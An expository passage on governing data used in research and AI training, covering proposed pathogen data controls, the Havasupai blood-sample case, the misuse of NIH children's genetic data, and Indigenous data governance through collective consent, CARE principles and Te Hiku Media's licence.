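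Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write specific rules and review them regularly. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and an independent body would hear appeals. Unlike many existing US rules on biological research, these would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories.

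They do not want NIH to run the system permanently, because NIH also funds much of the research it would have to judge. In testimony to Congress, Pannu (2025) recommended that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy formalise a targeted framework for data controls. That office could act sooner than a new board, but it would be less independent of the president.

Some US proposals put more emphasis on making biological data easier to use. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, from a US commission on biotechnology, recommends a single point of entry where researchers can find high-quality data, and standards to make that data ready for AI. This could conflict with stricter controls or give officials one place to apply them. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) tries to combine easier use with stricter controls by proposing a single system of tiered access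 to replace agencies' separate agreements.

Governments could also misuse the power to choose what models learn. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI alignment methods could serve censors, warns that the same data filters can suppress facts about historical events or remove whole viewpoints. Someone who alters public data can also affect the models that companies train on it, without those companies knowing. A filter for hazardous biology would need only a different keyword list and new training examples to remove reports of a massacre or criticism of a ruling party.

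Banning filters would not prevent this, since a government that wants to censor models can build its own filters. Developers could make abuse easier to detect by publishing the categories they remove, the share of data affected and the results of outside audits. They could not publish a complete list of excluded papers, because it would also be a guide to hazardous ones. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out.

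A US board would also have no authority over laboratories abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. If even one country published the same kind of data openly, developers everywhere could get it.

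## The Havasupai blood samples and community control of data

The proposed Pathogen Data Board would leave decisions about dangerous data to experts. Some Indigenous peoples want to decide for themselves how researchers use data about their members. They often cite the experience of the Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. Researchers at Arizona State University took members' blood for a study of diabetes, and scientists later used it for other research that donors say they never agreed to.

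### Blood for a diabetes study

Diabetes affected 45 percent of Havasupai men and 50 percent of Havasupai women, according to Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist who had worked with the Havasupai since 1963, to look into the problem. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the Havasupai probably would not be interested. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals' ruling in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), she nevertheless almost immediately prepared a successful grant application to study schizophrenia in the tribe. At that stage of the case, the court had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the tribe.

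Researchers took blood from more than 200 Havasupai people in the early 1990s. The staff collecting it mostly talked about diabetes, but the written consent form said the purpose was to study "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". From 1991, one collector asked only for spoken consent, so his donors never saw that wording. Also in 1991, Markow reported that tribe members' genes varied too little to be linked to diabetes.

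Researchers kept using the samples long after that. Drabiak-Syed counts 23 papers and dissertations based on them, 15 of which dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration. The migration research supported the theory that the tribe's ancestors came from Asia, whereas the Havasupai believe their people originated in the Grand Canyon. Usborne (2010) explains in *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* that this belief is also the basis of their claim to be the canyon's guardians.

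### The lawsuits and the settlement

In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, who had given blood, attended a doctoral student's presentation of research on the samples. She asked how he had obtained the donors' permission and did not get a clear answer. Two months later the tribe banished the university's employees from its reservation.

The tribe and 52 of its members filed separate lawsuits in 2004. A federal court dismissed several of the members' claims, including lack of informed consent. It reasoned that the donors had known they were agreeing to a blood draw, so their consent was valid even if the researchers had misled them about the project. It also rejected their privacy claims because they had given the blood voluntarily. Claims for negligence and emotional distress survived, but a state judge threw out both cases because the plaintiffs had not explained the sums they demanded. The Arizona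 Court of Appeals revived the cases in November 2008.

No court ever ruled on whether the later research was lawful, because the university settled on April 20, 2010, a date given by Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*. It agreed to:

- pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe
- return the remaining blood and the research documents derived from it
- end its approval of any research that used the samples
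- list the institutions to which it had sent samples
- work with the tribe for five years on health, education and economic development.

Markow said that she had done good science and that the tribe would have lost at trial. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* accepts that the consent form's wording would have permitted the other studies, but points out that a form is only evidence of what people agreed to. It suggests letting donors choose among any research, diabetes research only, and no research beyond the current study.

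### What removing names could not prevent

Removing names would have dealt with one of the failures Drabiak-Syed describes. Markow's laboratory sent out some samples with identifiers attached, and other researchers could use its code books to identify the donors.

An individual-level privacy guarantee would not have helped with the claims about schizophrenia. In a grant application, Markow put the rate at 7 percent among the Havasupai, compared with 1 percent in other populations. A pharmacist who oversaw medical services for the tribe knew of no study that could have produced this figure. If an employer believed it, they would consider any Havasupai applicant seven times as likely as other people to have the illness, including applicants who had never given blood.

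Differential privacy would not have hidden such a figure either. Even in a tribe of 650 people, Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 would typically change a rate of 7 percent by only about 0.4 percentage points.

Taking names off samples can also mean that no ethics committee considers the risk to the group. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains that US rules on human research do not cover samples that researchers have stripped of identifying information, although a group label left on them can still lead to stigma. Deleting the label "Havasupai" would reduce that risk, but then nobody could use the samples to find out why the tribe has so much diabetes.

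Some of the harm did not depend on what anyone learned from the blood. The Havasupai believe that the dead cannot rest if part of their body is missing at burial, and 32 donors had died by the time the university returned the samples. For their families, the wrong was keeping and using the blood without permission, and perfect anonymity would not have lessened it.

### Children's data and claims about race

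A strict access agreement can fail too. In January 2026, McIntire reported in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* that a small group of researchers had used restricted data to argue that some races are innately more intelligent than others. The data came from about 9,500 children in Philadelphia and more than 11,000 in the nationwide Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds both datasets and decides who may use them.

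Bryan Pesta, then a professor at Cleveland State University, applied for the Philadelphia data in April 2018, saying he would study sex differences in cognitive ability. McIntire quotes an email in which a collaborator called this topic "a sneaky way" to get data for research on race. Pesta denies misleading NIH. His later applications covered ancestry and mental health, and genetic scores for education, intelligence and schizophrenia.

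The Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, describes the agreement that came with the data in its 2025 ruling, *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ*. Pesta could use the data only for the project in his application and share them only with people the application covered. He also had to keep the data secure and tell NIH what he published.

The paper that he and three co-authors published in August 2019 gave them away. It claimed support for genes as a partial explanation of differences in average intelligence between Black and White Americans. The only social information in the data was the parents' education, so the paper could not account for family income and many other differences in how the children grew up. Scientists elsewhere complained to his university, and in September NIH ordered him to stop using the data. In 2021 it found three breaches:

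- He had studied intelligence under an application about mental health.
- He had uploaded genetic data to an unapproved server in the Netherlands, which predicted the children's skin colour.
- He had not reported the 2019 paper when he renewed his access.

NIH barred him from its restricted genetic data for three years, the heaviest penalty it had imposed until then. Cleveland State dismissed him in 2022, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal in November 2025. All three breaches concerned how he had handled the data and described his work. NIH discourages research that stigmatises groups, but it did not list stigmatisation as a breach.

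These penalties did not stop the harm from spreading. NIH had approved Pesta's request for the ABCD data about a year into its own investigation, and McIntire counts at least 16 papers from the two datasets. One collaborator apparently kept a copy of the Philadelphia data and refused to destroy it. Chatbots, including ChatGPT and Grok, have cited some of the papers in answers about race and intelligence.

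Known failures are rare compared with the amount of data shared. McIntire found 63 cases since 2007 in which researchers had improperly obtained or used NIH genetic data or left them open to theft, while NIH had approved more than 92,000 requests. The true number is probably higher, because a federal watchdog found that NIH lacks the resources to monitor downloads properly and may miss violations that nobody reports.

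The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* assured families that the researchers had received no names, addresses or birthdays. Withholding those details protects a child from being singled out, but the papers make claims about all Black children, including those outside the study. The study's leaders had decided not to tell families about the misuse because they believed the news would do more harm than good. SRCD, a society of child development researchers, and more than 160 scientists have since asked NIH for stronger protection and more accountability to the families.

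Differential privacy would have blocked only the crudest of these claims. One ranking of ABCD children by IQ included a group of 17 Pacific Islanders. Suppose NIH had released only averages, with scores limited to a 90-point range and Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. The noise in the average for 17 children would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, which would make their place in the ranking meaningless. For a group of 5,000 children, it would be about 0.05 points. Comparisons between large groups would therefore barely change, and people could still mistake a gap in test scores for evidence of a genetic cause.

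NIH now makes applicants for the ABCD data complete training and pass a test. This may prevent careless breaches, but not deliberate ones. A secure research environment, like those proposed for virus data, would help more. But its staff would need a rule about which analyses to refuse, and a new government can change that rule. In early 2025, NIH removed skin colour, ancestry and ethnicity from its description of stigmatising research in the guidelines for one large genetic database.

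### Consent from a tribe as well as its members

Tribes that control their own data do not have to rely on an agency's rules. They still cannot rely on individual consent alone, because data from members who take part reveals a good deal about those who refuse. If 7 percent of 200 randomly chosen Havasupai carried a gene variant, a researcher could estimate the rate for all 650 with a typical error of about 1.5 percentage points. *Collective consent* means researchers also need permission from the community.

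The table compares this with three other forms of community control.

| Control | Who decides | What they can refuse | Enforcement once someone has trained a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective consent | A tribal council or other accepted representatives | A study or a new use of its data | Weak unless a contract also covers models |
| Tribal research review | A board or committee that the tribe appoints | Studies, data sharing and sometimes publications | Contract claims against the researchers, and loss of future access |
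| CARE principles | Whoever has authority under the community's own rules | Nothing without a law, contract or policy behind them | Only through that law, contract or policy |
| Community data licence | The organisation that looks after the data | Access, or uses that break the licence | Legal action against a user who accepted the licence |

The Havasupai case shows why permission alone does not give a community control of its data. According to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*, the tribal council authorised the diabetes research in May 1990. The university then kept the samples in its freezers, and the council could not tell what happened to them.

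Many tribes now have their own review boards or committees. Their contracts may restrict data sharing, let the tribe read papers before publication and require researchers to return the data at the end. As governments, tribes can also keep researchers off their land, but enforcing the contracts beyond it can be difficult. *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* reports interviews with 42 people, including tribal leaders, scientists and members of review boards, who described gaps in the current oversight of genetic data.

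Written guidelines do not always fill such gaps. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a review of 38 guidelines, found that many included promises to protect a community without specifying how. Some recommended broad consent for "future research", which could lead to much the same dispute as the form the Havasupai signed.

The 2010 settlement did not have to address AI models trained on the donors' data. If a laboratory had trained a model on the genomes of the 200 donors to predict diabetes, returning the blood and deleting the files would have left the model unchanged, and its owner could still have applied it to any member of the tribe. A contract would therefore have to specify who may hold the model's weights, who may use the model and when its owner must delete it.

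Regulators have occasionally ordered such deletions. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Such an order works only if the company has not already released the weights. A tribe would be safer running its own secure research environment and deciding whether researchers may take a finished model out.

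### The CARE principles and a licence for Māori speech

In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles, which stand for Collective Benefit, Authority to Control, Responsibility and Ethics. They complement the earlier FAIR principles, under which scientists should make data easy to find, access, combine and reuse. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020) describes a tension between Indigenous peoples' rights over their data and the push for open data and machine learning. A dataset could meet all the FAIR principles and still let anyone train a model that harms the people described in the data.

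The Native Nations Institute's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) calls the CARE principles "high-level guidance". The principles do not specify which body speaks for a community or what happens to a company that ignores it. A Global Indigenous Data Alliance statement of the same name refers readers to local standards, such as an Australian code of research ethics. A funder could enforce the principles by making a community's approval a condition of its grants, but a developer who did not need the money could still ignore them.

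A licence sets binding terms for a particular collection of data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built speech recognition software from recordings of volunteers reading Māori phrases. Under its Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence, Te Hiku is the data's guardian, not its owner. It grants access only to organisations that agree to respect Māori values, use the data only as the speakers consented, and pass benefits back to Māori.

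Te Hiku can refuse a company that wants the recordings for surveillance, and it can take legal action against a licensee that breaks its promises. But it would first have to discover the breach, which is hard if the company doesn't disclose its training data. The licence also doesn't cover recordings from elsewhere, and developers need any one collection less as a language is broadcast more widely. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022, on internet audio that included Māori.

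### Members who disagree or belong to several groups

A community's decision binds people who would have chosen differently. A Havasupai woman with diabetes might welcome research that could help her, even if her council rejects it. If a study needs both her consent and the council's, nobody can enrol her against her will, but the council can still stop her from taking part. A council might also block a study that would expose its own failures, such as a badly run clinic.

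Refusing research also has medical drawbacks. *NAM* (2012) reports that the Havasupai settlement discouraged cooperation across Indian Country and that some tribes wanted to end all work with genetic research institutions. Indigenous people make up less than 0.05 percent of participants in genetic studies worldwide, according to *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, so the findings may not apply to them. Allowing research only on a named disease, with a quick way to request further permission, would probably harm patients less than a general ban.

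When a person has ties to several communities, it is unclear whose approval should be required. Suppose a child has a Havasupai mother and a Navajo father. If both nations must approve any use of her genome, either can keep her out of research that the other supports. If one nation's approval is enough, that nation can release information about the other. A narrower rule would let her take part in a general study of diabetes with her parents' consent, but require each nation's approval before anyone publishes results about that nation.

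### Groups with nobody to refuse for them

Black children in the ABCD Study live all over the United States and, like the late-night shoppers a lender might turn away, have no institution that can give or refuse consent for them as a group. One of the papers McIntire describes created its own category, "USA Black", which excluded Black children with Hispanic or white heritage or a recent immigrant background.

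The ABCD Study could let participants elect a panel with the power to reject research proposals. Such a panel would have had good reason to ask what Pesta planned to do, and to tell families when it found out. It could speak for the 11,000 families in the study, but not for the millions of other people the researchers applied their conclusions to. Those people would still depend on bans on particular uses, like the ones in the EU's AI Act.

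Even a well-organised community cannot control what others reveal about it. The theory that the first Americans came from Asia draws on archaeology and on DNA from many peoples, so researchers could have applied it to the Havasupai even if the tribe had refused to give any samples. The Havasupai would have had much more control over claims about schizophrenia or inbreeding within the tribe, because researchers could hardly test those without Havasupai blood or medical records.
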